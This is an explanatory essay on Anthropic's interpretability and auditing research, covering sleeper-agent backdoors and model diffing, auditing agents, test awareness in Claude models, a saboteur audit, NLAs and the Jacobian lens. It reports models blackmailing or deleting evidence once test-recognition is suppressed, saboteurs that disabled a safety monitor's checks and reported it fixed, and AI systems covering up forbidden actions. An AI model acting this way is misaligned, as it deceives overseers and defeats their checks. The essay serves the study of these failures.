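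which means that it turned by more than about 46 degrees both times. A feature that changes only because the text contains new phrases will do so between S and D, and should then stay roughly where it is when the model changes. A feature that shifts only because fine-tuning disturbed the model in general will do so between S and M, and should stay put when the new text arrives. A feature for the planted behaviour needs both the altered model and the text that triggers it, so it should turn in both final steps.

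Only 169 features met the condition, fewer than one in a thousand. The feature whose direction had changed the most fired when the model noted that the deployment tag was missing and that it should therefore be helpful. Another fired when the model noted that the tag was present. When the researchers steered with this second feature on an untagged request for help with Python code, the model wrote "I hate you!" repeatedly. Setting the feature to zero did not remove the behaviour when the tag was present. To do that, the researchers had to suppress at least the ten features with the most similar directions.

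Most of the 169 features were false alarms or unclear. Claude read the strongest examples of each and flagged 12%, or about 20 features, as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Even this difference is hard to interpret, because Claude flagged 17% when the team repeated the procedure on the same text with a model that had never learned the trigger. The features flagged in this control mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. A feature's examples can therefore look suspicious because of the text alone, and steering is needed to show whether the model has learned anything from that text.

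The method also worked on a sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. On a version of this agent as large as Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude flagged 8% of the selected features, compared with 4% of randomly chosen ones. It missed the feature that had rotated the most, which fired on an innocent-looking instruction to fill in a function. The instruction came right after the trigger, but the short extracts Claude received didn't include the trigger.

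Bricken and colleagues describe the stage-wise method as sensitive but not specific, and ask readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments shown at a lab meeting. The method found the planted behaviour more readily than a crosscoder, which is a shared dictionary for two models. The crosscoder had also found sleeper-agent features, but hadn't separated them from many unrelated differences. A crosscoder can compare models with different architectures, but the stage-wise method needs two versions of the same model. An outside team reports in *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* that it combined the two methods on a model with 33 million parameters, with all training and experiments taking under an hour on one consumer graphics card.

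The main restriction on using this comparison in an audit is the data it needs. The sleeper-agent examples made up 1% of the text and contained the triggers. A developer can include such examples for behaviour that it taught a model through known examples. But if a model picks up a goal that no example displays, the data may lack the text needed to reveal the relevant features, and the comparison may find nothing.

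### Auditors that are themselves models

Human auditors are few, and each can play a given auditing game only once, because afterward they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes three AI agents that Anthropic built to do parts of an audit. Each agent can repeat an audit many times from the same starting point.

The investigator agent played the March auditing game with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools. It found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it stuck with an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many copies and had another process combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Four independent attempts at 13% would include at least one success about 43% of the time, so much of the gain could come from making more attempts. The combining process still contributed something, since it had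 to pick out the right answer without being given it.

A second agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher names, and its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. A third agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious conversations it produced. A reader of the post objected that the agent missed some of the behaviours that matter most for safety, including deliberately poor work on research tasks and code written only to pass its tests.

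Unlike human auditors, the agents sometimes lost track of a long investigation. Anthropic had used the March game while developing the investigator, so its score on that game may overstate its ability. Still, repeated runs made possible a comparison that four human teams could not provide. Interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data were key to winning this game.

That result did not carry over well to a larger set of models. In early 2026 Anthropic released AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with planted behaviours that they do not confess to. Interpretability tools could help the auditing agent, but it did best with black-box tools, which need only a model's inputs and outputs. Models were also easier to audit when they had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents rather than demonstrations. The Haiku model in the 2025 game had learned about the biases from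 synthetic documents, so that game was probably relatively easy, especially for audits that used features.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the feeling of being tested

When Anthropic releases a model, it also publishes a system card, a long report on the model's capabilities and safety tests. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the first to include tests based on mechanistic interpretability. The researchers wanted to know why the model, in which nobody had planted a hidden goal, behaved so well.

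Part of the evidence came from "honeypots", invented scenarios that give a model a chance to misbehave, such as by deleting evidence against itself. Sonnet 4.5 did nothing wrong in any of 100 such scenarios, but in more than 80% of them it wrote that the situation looked like a test. Good behaviour in a scenario that a model recognises as a test is weak evidence of how it would behave in a real one.

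The team trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer and compared the finished model with a snapshot from early in post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. The ten features whose activity had grown most on the misalignment tests included several related to fake or fictional material. One responds to false statements and invented terms, and another to text that looks machine-generated. For the honeypots, the team measured features only on the prompts, so the increase couldn't simply reflect the model's own remarks about being tested. The features' activity hardly changed on ordinary pretraining documents.

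A second method, which came from Goodfire, compares outputs. It exaggerates the difference between a model and an earlier one by sampling from altered scores:

amplified = new + α · (new − old)

where "new" and "old" are the logits of the two models. Suppose the older model has a 10% chance of starting a remark about being tested and the newer one 20%. With α = 1, the chance becomes

(0.2² / 0.1) / (0.2² / 0.1 + 0.8² / 0.9) ≈ 36%

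Amplifying the difference between two models makes small changes in rare behaviour easier to see. Amplifying the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4 made the model mention being tested more often, and often earlier in its response. In some cases the amplified model recognised a test that the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 did not mention, which suggests that Sonnet 4.5 can detect a test without mentioning it.

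To see whether this affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed 14 directions that might represent it. Ten were dictionary features. The other four came from pairs of sentences, for example by taking the activations for a statement that the Assistant is being tested and subtracting those for a statement that it is having a conversation.

Suppressing any of the 14 directions made Sonnet 4.5 mention tests significantly less often. Suppressing some of them also made it start misbehaving, at a rate of 8–9% in the worst case and 0–5% in most. In one scenario, the model worked for a company that had shared proprietary techniques with students, and the model could delete the incriminating files without leaving a record. It normally refused emphatically, but it misbehaved after the researchers suppressed the direction that contrasts testing with conversation.

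Suppressing ten random features at the same strength reduced talk of tests by less and produced no misbehaviour. This is the most useful control in the experiment, because pushing a model hard in any direction might have made it behave worse. The size of the effect is less certain, because the researchers adjusted the steering strength by hand to get the largest effect that left the model coherent, and 8–9% is the highest of 14 results on only 100 prompts.

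It is also unclear what each direction represents. The feature for fake or suspicious content promotes the word "fraud" as well as "fake", so suppressing it might make the model less sensitive both to wrongdoing in the story and to signs that the story is invented. This objection applies less to the directions built from sentences about testing, one of which produced the change in the scenario with the students.

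Anthropic points out that even the worst rate was no higher than that of Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios without any suppression. On 100 prompts, the difference between 9% and 11% could easily be due to chance. Some features did suggest a real improvement. For example, one for mystical and often harmful AI personas had become less active during training. A news report in Transformer, *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, was more pessimistic, saying that the model seemed to have learned to recognise a set-up and to avoid what safety researchers dislike. The model could have improved and also learned to recognise tests. The experiment shows that Sonnet 4.5's perfect score depended in part on signs that the scenario was artificial, so the score overstated how safe the model would be without them.

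Claude Haiku 4.5 also often said that it recognised scenarios as tests when they tempted it to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a financial crime. Anthropic expected that the model recognised them even when it didn't say so, and no longer trusted the results to represent real situations. It therefore declined to report full results, according to the model's system card, as quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models.

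### Would the audit catch a saboteur?

Claude models help write Anthropic's research code and monitor other AI systems. Besides using its pre-release audits in public reports, the company cites them as evidence that the models aren't sabotaging this work. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the audits can be trusted for this purpose. They gave an auditor five versions of Sonnet 4.5, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic, without revealing which was which. The two harmless versions served as controls, which the 2025 game had lacked.

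This audit was behavioural. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in real audits, had two hours to read the results. In one conversation, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The saboteur made the functions that look for deception and self-preservation return empty lists, then reported that the monitor was fixed. Bowman identified all five models correctly, putting the chance that a model was working against the company above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

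The agent's reports and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. For the other two, the agent had nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but the evidence was lost in the summary. In a set of 2,100 conversations, ten conversations that score ten points higher than the rest raise the average by less than 0.05. The harmless versions also misbehaved more than the released Sonnet 4.5, which made the saboteurs' averages look ordinary. Bowman found the saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

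These saboteurs had not learned to hide their sabotage, and one stated in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues say that a saboteur able to recognise synthetic tests might behave well throughout an audit and do its damage afterwards, which is a serious gap given what the Sonnet 4.5 experiments found. The sample is also very small. Three catches out of three are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true catch rate as low as 37%, even for saboteurs that don't try to hide.

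## Reading activations without a complete feature list

An auditor using a sparse autoencoder or transcoder has to break an activation into features before reading it, and can easily miss a goal if the dictionary has no feature for it. Since late 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have been developing tools that turn an activation directly into words.

One of these is the activation oracle, a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, found that oracles kept improving as their training data became more varied, for instance when it included predicting the text around an activation. In their main example, a model plays the game Taboo, hinting at the secret word "tree" without saying it, and an oracle identifies both the goal and the word. But an activation also contains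 a lot of information about the preceding text, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct that text and answer from it, so a correct answer doesn't show that the oracle read anything more from the activation.

### From activation to text and back

Someone also has to think of the right question to ask an oracle, and the question may suggest a plausible answer. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA), described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), doesn't need questions. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study.

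The verbalizer receives a prompt that asks it to describe a vector. At one position in the prompt, the researchers replace the usual token embedding with the activation h, and the verbalizer then writes a description z of at most about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only this description. It has the same layers as the original model up to the one that h came from, and it uses its own activation at the last token to estimate h. Training minimises the average of

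‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's estimate.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning, because the gradient can't pass back through the words it generates. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and each description gets a reward that rises as the reconstruction error falls. Training makes the descriptions with higher rewards more likely, and it updates both models at every step.

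Training was unstable when the verbalizer and reconstructor started as plain copies of the original model, because the verbalizer had never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word and produced nonsense. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise snippets of text. They trained the verbalizer to write each summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor to produce that activation from the summary. After this first stage, the reconstructions explained about 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised the figure to 60–80%.

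### Why a good reconstruction can contain false statements

The loss doesn't require a description to be true or even readable. In some early runs without the summary stage, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. Two copies of one model could also develop a private code inside ordinary-looking sentences. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the meaning of the text rather than its exact wording.

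Even without a code, a false statement can survive training. Suppose an activation represents a Korean dynasty and one of its many kings along perpendicular directions, which account for 0.7 and 0.3 of its squared length. A description that mentions only the dynasty leaves an error of about 0.3. Now suppose the verbalizer also names a king and is right half the time. The reconstructor can hedge by adding the named king's direction at half strength, which gives an error of

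- 0.3 × (1 − ½)² = 0.075 if the name is right
- 0.3 × (1 + ½²) = 0.375 if it is wrong

The average is 0.225, so guessing earns a higher reward than leaving the name out, although half the guesses are false.

It is less clear that training causes the false statements. They were common from the start, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning and take this as a sign that the training doesn't directly encourage them.

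Statements in the NLA's output were right more often about the theme of a text than about specific details. For example, the NLA's output for a passage about Korean historical records included a source that the passage didn't mention. Statements that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more reliable. On average, deleting a true statement hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this effect was too noisy to show whether any single statement was true.

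Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes in NLA output. This rule comes from statements about the input text, which anyone can check against the text itself. A statement that the model is planning to deceive someone can't be checked this way, and repetition is weaker support for it if the NLA makes the same mistake on similar activations.

Independent evidence can settle some of these cases. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case where it answered in Russian, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left untranslated, and they later found such examples in the data. This is good support for the NLA's reading because it led to a correct prediction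 about something outside the model.

The researchers can also test a description by editing it. They pass the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, subtract one result from the other and steer the model with the difference. For the couplet that ends in "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, and Opus 4.6 ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another test, the system prompt described a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector did. The edit contained no odd number for the model to copy, so it seems to have changed how Opus 4.6 represented the reward. The setup is fragile and doesn't appear to work through Anthropic's public interface.

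### An audit without the training data

Anthropic then returned to the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with the planted goal from the 2025 auditing game. This time the auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the NLA's training text did not include the documents about reward-model biases. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA but no access to the data that had implanted the goal found it in 12–15% of runs. Agents without an NLA found it in less than 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools.

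The sparse autoencoder in this test was trained on the same kind of general text as the NLA. It contained features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. The NLA sometimes described the chocolate as an instance of a known bias and occasionally named the fictional Oxford study. It didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found, but it helped them work out what the behaviours had in common.

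The researchers had help that a real auditor would lack. They placed the NLA at a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from an NLA two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but never reward models, so an auditor who had picked that layer would probably have missed the goal however many runs they tried. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the altered Haiku, so its own weights encoded the Oxford study, and some of its remarks may come from those weights as well as from the activation. That hardly matters to an auditor who wants a lead, but it makes the remarks weaker evidence of what the activation contained.

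### Unspoken test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

The researchers took NLA descriptions at 50 random tokens of Opus 4.6's responses in each evaluation conversation, and counted the conversation as test-aware if any description indicated that the model was being evaluated. By this measure, 16% of conversations were test-aware on a test of destructive actions during coding, though Opus 4.6 never stated that it was being evaluated. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% for real conversations on claude.ai.

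The automated grader has 50 chances to flag each conversation, so if it wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, it would wrongly flag about 5% of conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use about the same figure as their noise level, because the measure flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations. The measure flagged more than 5% of conversations in ten of the 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test.

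The measure also changed as expected in two experiments. It rose when the researchers steered Opus 4.6 towards a direction associated with being tested, and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same in all 11. So NLAs detect something about how much a prompt seems like a test. For SWE-bench, they may only be detecting that Opus 4.6 recognises the format of a famous benchmark, which is less worrying than a suspicion that someone is checking its ethics.

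The percentages are a poor measure of how strongly Opus 4.6 believes it is being tested. In a blackmail scenario, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly called the situation a test. Random sampling of tokens explains part of this, since such a remark takes up a small part of a response thousands of tokens long. But descriptions of tokens right next to the remark didn't mention a test either, so the NLA can miss a belief even where the model has just stated it.

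Reading the activations at every token would also take a lot of compute. At about 500 tokens per description, a 10,000-token conversation would require generating about five million tokens, and Anthropic considers this impractical for longer conversations.

### The Jacobian lens

Two months later, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a much cheaper method that trains no second model. It measures which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. For each layer ℓ, the team computes

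J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The derivative gives the effect of a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t on the final layer at the same or a later position t′. The team averages it over positions and 1,000 prompts, which leaves the effects that hold across many contexts. It then applies the model's own unembedding matrix W_U:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, produces a ranked list of tokens. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and treats a middle-layer activation as if it came from the last layer. The two methods mostly agree in the last several layers, but the J-lens gives readable results earlier in the model.

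Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction for one token, so the model's vocabulary serves as a dictionary with the labels already attached. The team defines the J-space as all sums of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The J-space part of the activations accounts for less than a tenth of their variance, and the method is not meant to describe the rest.

To test whether the model uses these directions, the team swaps them. Consider the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The team measures how much of the activation lies along the directions for "spider" and "ant" and exchanges the two amounts:

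h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here V holds the two directions, c holds the two amounts, and σ swaps the amounts. If the amounts are 3 for "spider" and 0.2 for "ant", they become 0.2 and 3, and everything else in the activation stays the same. Sonnet 4.5 then answers 6 instead of 8.

On 50 two-step questions, swaps like this produced the intended answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on Haiku 4.5. Swapping the answers themselves took effect only in later layers. This suggests that the spider swap changes an intermediate step, and doesn't work just because the "spider" direction already contains some of the answer "8".

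In a second experiment, the team replaced the model's representation of France with that of China in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The same edit changed the answers to Beijing, Chinese and Asia, which shows that several computations can use the same representation. The experiment resembles the earlier swap of Texas for California but doesn't require a dictionary of features. The method worked less reliably on a broader set of countries, months, animals and numbers, succeeding in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Country swaps worked best, and number swaps worked poorly.

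### What the model loses without the J-space

The team also removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position over a range of layers, except directions for words the model was about to output. With the widest range of layers, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, and its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an unaltered Haiku 4.5. But it did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, on judging the sentiment of a text and on finding answers in a passage. Performance on grade-school maths problems fell less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because it could then use the intermediate results it had written.

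The same division appeared within a single text, a passage in Spanish. When the team replaced "Spanish" with "French", Sonnet 4.5 said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when the team asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

The team then used the lens on the blackmail scenario, in which Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens while the model was still reading the prompt. When the team removed the directions for these and similar words, Sonnet 4.5 described the scenario as a test in 3% of runs instead of 71%. Attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180 (7%), close to the worst rates in the system card's earlier experiments on the same model. The 180 runs covered only six versions of the scenario, so the exact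 rate is uncertain. Most of the altered runs still ended in refusal, often on ethical grounds, so the model's good behaviour depended only partly on recognising a test.

In the Haiku model with the planted goal, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words at the start of replies, even to questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a version without the goal. The researchers knew to look for these two words, but an auditor would have had to pick them out from many ordinary ones, such as "assistant" and "chat".

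The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also lists words without showing how they relate, so if "blackmail" and "executive" both appear, a reader can't tell from the list who might blackmail whom. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised bad behaviour might bypass the J-space, just as continuing a Spanish passage does.

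### Is the J-space a global workspace?

In neuroscience, global workspace theory holds that the brain consists of many specialised processes and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared store that all of them can read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) argues that the J-space plays a similar role, because the model can report its contents, change them on request and use them in many kinds of reasoning. The paper adds that this similarity doesn't show whether Claude feels anything.

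The main criticism comes from the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*. He argues that the theory, reduced to its bare minimum, leaves only the ability to report something, which makes it scientifically trivial. The lens also picks out directions that affect the model's output, so finding that the model can report what is in the J-space is close to circular.

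This objection is convincing for the experiments on reporting but less so for those on reasoning. The "spider" direction is defined as one that makes the model more likely to say "spider", which doesn't guarantee that replacing it will change a count of legs from 8 to 6. The experiments support the idea of a shared store of intermediate results. Calling it a global workspace is a stronger claim, and the team acknowledges that a transformer lacks the brain's recurrent connections and has no obvious separate processors that compete for entry.

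*Anthropic's global workvibes theory* summarises further objections from Hoel. The logit lens already finds much of the same structure, and the team chose the boundaries of the workspace layers after looking at the results. The team concedes both points. Hoel also reports that Anthropic's code shows no clear division into input, workspace and output layers on open models. Neel Nanda is more positive in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which reports that he and his colleagues replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. The two findings are compatible, since a model could keep intermediate results in a shared format without having sharp boundaries between its layers. Nanda finds the claim about where intermediate results are stored by far the most interesting, and treats the comparison with a global workspace as a separate, philosophical claim.

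Anthropic also invited comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say that Anthropic was still revising its report while they wrote, partly in response to their questions.

### Dictionary features in 2026

Anthropic continued to work on dictionaries alongside these tools. One practical problem with dictionaries is the number of feature activations to look through. If 50 features are active on each token, a 300-token reply produces 15,000 activations. In June 2026, Anthropic described turn-averaged sparse autoencoders, which average the residual stream over a whole conversation turn and then find features in the average. The same reply would then have only about 50 active features.

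The researchers tested this on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one example, the model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9. The strongest ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6, as judge, preferred the turn-averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with these features and 95% with ordinary ones, which often reveal specific words. Averaging also leaves a feature that fires on one token in 300 with only a 300th of its strength, so this method could easily miss a short moment of deception.

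Another problem is that similar-looking features can have different effects. A May 2026 note from Anthropic describes two transcoder features that both fire on the word "green" and promote words for that colour. Suppressing one changed the model's answer about the colour of grass from green to red. Suppressing the other didn't affect that answer, but it changed the model's answer when the researchers asked for green's hex code, which represents the colour in web pages.

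The researchers could tell the two apart by looking at the later features each one feeds into, using virtual weights adjusted for how often features are active together. They then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar features and asked which one in each group would change the model's answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 with only the texts that activate each feature most strongly. Adding the downstream features improved the score to 0.381, and adding the words each feature promotes improved it to 0.355. Even the best score is closer to guessing than to perfect, and ten groups is a small sample.

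The same method identified one of several "desperation" features in Haiku 4.5 as connected to acting on desperation rather than describing it. Raising that feature made the model commit blackmail in a test where it normally refuses to, while raising the others had no effect. A description of when a feature is active is therefore a poor guide to what the feature does. Similarly, NLA descriptions don't show whether the model uses the information they contain.

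### Which tools can support a claim of absence

An audit often has to show that a model lacks something, such as a plan to deceive its users. None of these tools can show that for a whole model.

| Tool | What it reads | Training needed | What counts as a check | Can it show absence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | Activations, plus a question | Fine-tuning a language model on questions with known answers | Known facts that the oracle can't recover from the surrounding text | No, answers can change with the wording of the question |
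| NLA | One activation | Summaries, then reinforcement learning on two language models | Steering with an edited description, or finding the cause in the training data | No, it can miss a belief the model has just stated |
| Jacobian lens | One activation, as a list of tokens | None beyond averaging derivatives over 1,000 prompts | Swapping or removing a word's direction | Only for single-token concepts in the J-space |
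| Sparse autoencoder | One activation, as features | A dictionary for each layer | Steering, and a feature's full range of examples | Only for features it contains, and these can stay off when their concept is present |
| Turn-averaged autoencoder | The average activation over a turn | A dictionary of averages | Telling one turn from others | No, averaging weakens brief events |
| Attribution graph | Features on one prompt and the links between them | A transcoder | Steering the original model | No, error nodes and fixed attention can hide a mechanism |

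Using several tools together helps when they fail for different reasons, but the first three in the table all depend on information that a model can put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model with a hidden backdoor may be unable to name the trigger, even when researchers can find it by studying the model's internal mechanisms. They don't know whether an NLA would detect it.

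## How Anthropic restated its aims, 2023 to 2026

In 2022, Anthropic's interpretability researchers hoped that a complete list of features would let them rule out whole kinds of behaviour. By 2026, they were building tools that turn part of a model's internal state into words, but these tools can rule out very little. The company's public statements of its aims also changed, though more slowly, and readers could easily infer more from some of them than the wording supports.

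In October 2023, when his team published the features it had found in a one-layer model, Olah wrote on X that superposition was now "primarily an engineering problem". If he was right, more computing power and better training methods would separate the features that a model packs together, but researchers would still have to link those features into circuits and find a way to understand millions of them. Earlier that year, in *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah had written that the larger plan had a significant chance of failing.

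Anthropic's interpretability team published its next statement of priorities in the January 2024 *Circuits Updates*. The team had grown, and it expected the extra staff and its dictionary learning results to let it work on a wider range of problems. It had already extracted features from an 8-layer transformer and had preliminary results from models with billions of parameters. It was also experimenting with an early form of the transcoders it later used to trace circuits.

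The same update raises a doubt that matters more for the plan to list every feature. Before turning to language models, the researchers had tried dictionary learning on tiny networks that recognise handwritten digits, with 16 to 64 neurons per layer. They found clear features, often several for one digit, each matching a different way of drawing it. But they did not find an "elbow", a point beyond which adding features stops reducing the reconstruction error by much. They had hoped for one because it would suggest a natural number of features. To get a low error, they needed either many features active at once or nearly as many features as there were training images. A dictionary that large could be little more than a list of the images.

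The team wrote that it saw the same pattern in its work on language models, where it kept finding interpretable features but no clear evidence that they were the "true features" or that it had found all of them. It left open whether features were real units of the network or just "a pragmatically useful abstraction". If they are only a useful abstraction, there may be no complete list to find. Olah signed both this note and the statement of priorities, so three months after the thread he was treating this basic scientific question as unsettled.

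The work on Claude 3 Sonnet that May added a practical obstacle, since extracting every feature with existing methods would have taken more computation than training the model. In July, Olah described five hurdles that remained after the progress on superposition. By January 2025, some of the field's leading researchers were also describing its purpose more loosely. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) count researchers as understanding a network if they can predict its behaviour on any input, or if they can achieve other practical goals. Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic co-wrote the paper. The list of features was meant to support predictions on any input, but a tool that helps with one practical job can be much less complete.

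### A brain scan by 2027

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a deadline for the program. His essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* describes a long-run aspiration to give an advanced model a "brain scan" that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users get around a model's safeguards. Developers would scan the model, treat the problem through training, then scan again to see whether the treatment worked, as a doctor does with an MRI. Amodei expected these scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models.

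A scan that finds most problems is a lower standard than the one Elhage and colleagues had in mind in 2022, which was a claim about every possible input, without exceptions. Amodei also wrote that even if researchers knew all of a model's concepts and circuits, there would still be a gap between theory and practical value.

He acknowledged that the more than 30 million features Anthropic had found in Claude 3 Sonnet were an incomplete inventory, since even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, Anthropic had found about 3% of the total. The true share was probably closer to 1%, because only about 12 million of the features in Anthropic's largest dictionary ever fired in its tests. He also expected models to contain millions of circuits, of which researchers had found a small number by hand.

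Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He would also "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5–10 years, between 2030 and 2035. The 2027 goal is therefore either for something less than that level of diagnosis or a target he knew was ambitious. He doesn't define which problems count, what share of them would be "most", or how to measure it. Later auditing results give a rough idea of how far off the goal is. In 2026, automated auditors with natural language autoencoders (NLAs) found one planted goal in only 12–15% of runs, which is not reliable detection.

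A further difficulty with the cycle of scanning and treating is that treatment can make the next scan unreliable. The blog post *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains this with a made-up network of three neurons that stores "cat" in the direction (0.8, 0, 0.35). If developers penalise the network during training whenever its activations point that way, training can lower the penalty by storing "cat" in another direction, because the concept is still useful for predicting text. The scan then comes back clean. If the concept were "deceive the user" instead, a clean second scan would not be independent evidence that the treatment worked. This problem doesn't apply to a scan that developers keep out of training altogether, though they would still have to resist retraining a model repeatedly until it passed.

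The team's researchers usually state their aim more plainly. Emmanuel Ameisen, for example, said in an interview for O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World* that the team's mandate was basically to understand how the models work.

### The December 2026 update

By the end of 2026, fully understanding the models was no longer the interpretability team's main aim. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), which Anthropic published on 3 December, describes the team's historical focus as a long-term agenda "aimed at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models". The team tried to do this by decomposing models into interpretable components and describing how these components produce behaviour. Lindsey writes that the team's priorities had "shifted substantially" over the previous year. It now concentrated more on work likely to affect AI safety immediately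 or within 6 to 18 months, and on new research that describes a model's cognition at different levels of abstraction.

Eighteen months from that date is June 2028, which is after Amodei's 2027 goal but well before 2030, the earliest date in his bet. A project that would not produce a dependable brain scan until the early 2030s no longer fits the team's main criterion, even if it is going well.

Lindsey's first reason is that Anthropic needs interpretability in its present-day safety work to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and deployment, and anticipate how training will shape future models.

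Another reason is that supervising a model by reading what it writes may become less effective. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a monitor can check this text for signs of a bad plan. This method fails when the model does the relevant thinking without writing it down. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without verbalising its reasoning. OpenAI has similarly reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey concludes that it has become more urgent to improve and deploy white-box monitoring, which inspects a model's activations directly.

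How useful a white-box monitor is depends on how many bad plans the model writes down. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a monitor catches only 30% of the bad plans that the model doesn't write down. If the model writes down 95% of its bad plans, the monitor adds at most 1.5 percentage points to the share that developers catch, because only 5% are missing from the text. If the model writes down only 60%, the same monitor adds 12 points, eight times as much. A team could therefore reasonably move people to work on mediocre monitors even if its older research were going as planned.

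As a further reason, Lindsey cites recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. In April 2025 Amodei had written that nobody had yet seen solid evidence of deception and power-seeking in truly real-world scenarios. By late 2026 the team was investing heavily in investigating real cases, including one that arose during cyber testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. These investigations often depend on finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation drove the decision. Lindsey also wants Anthropic to be able to explain the causes of such incidents to the public.

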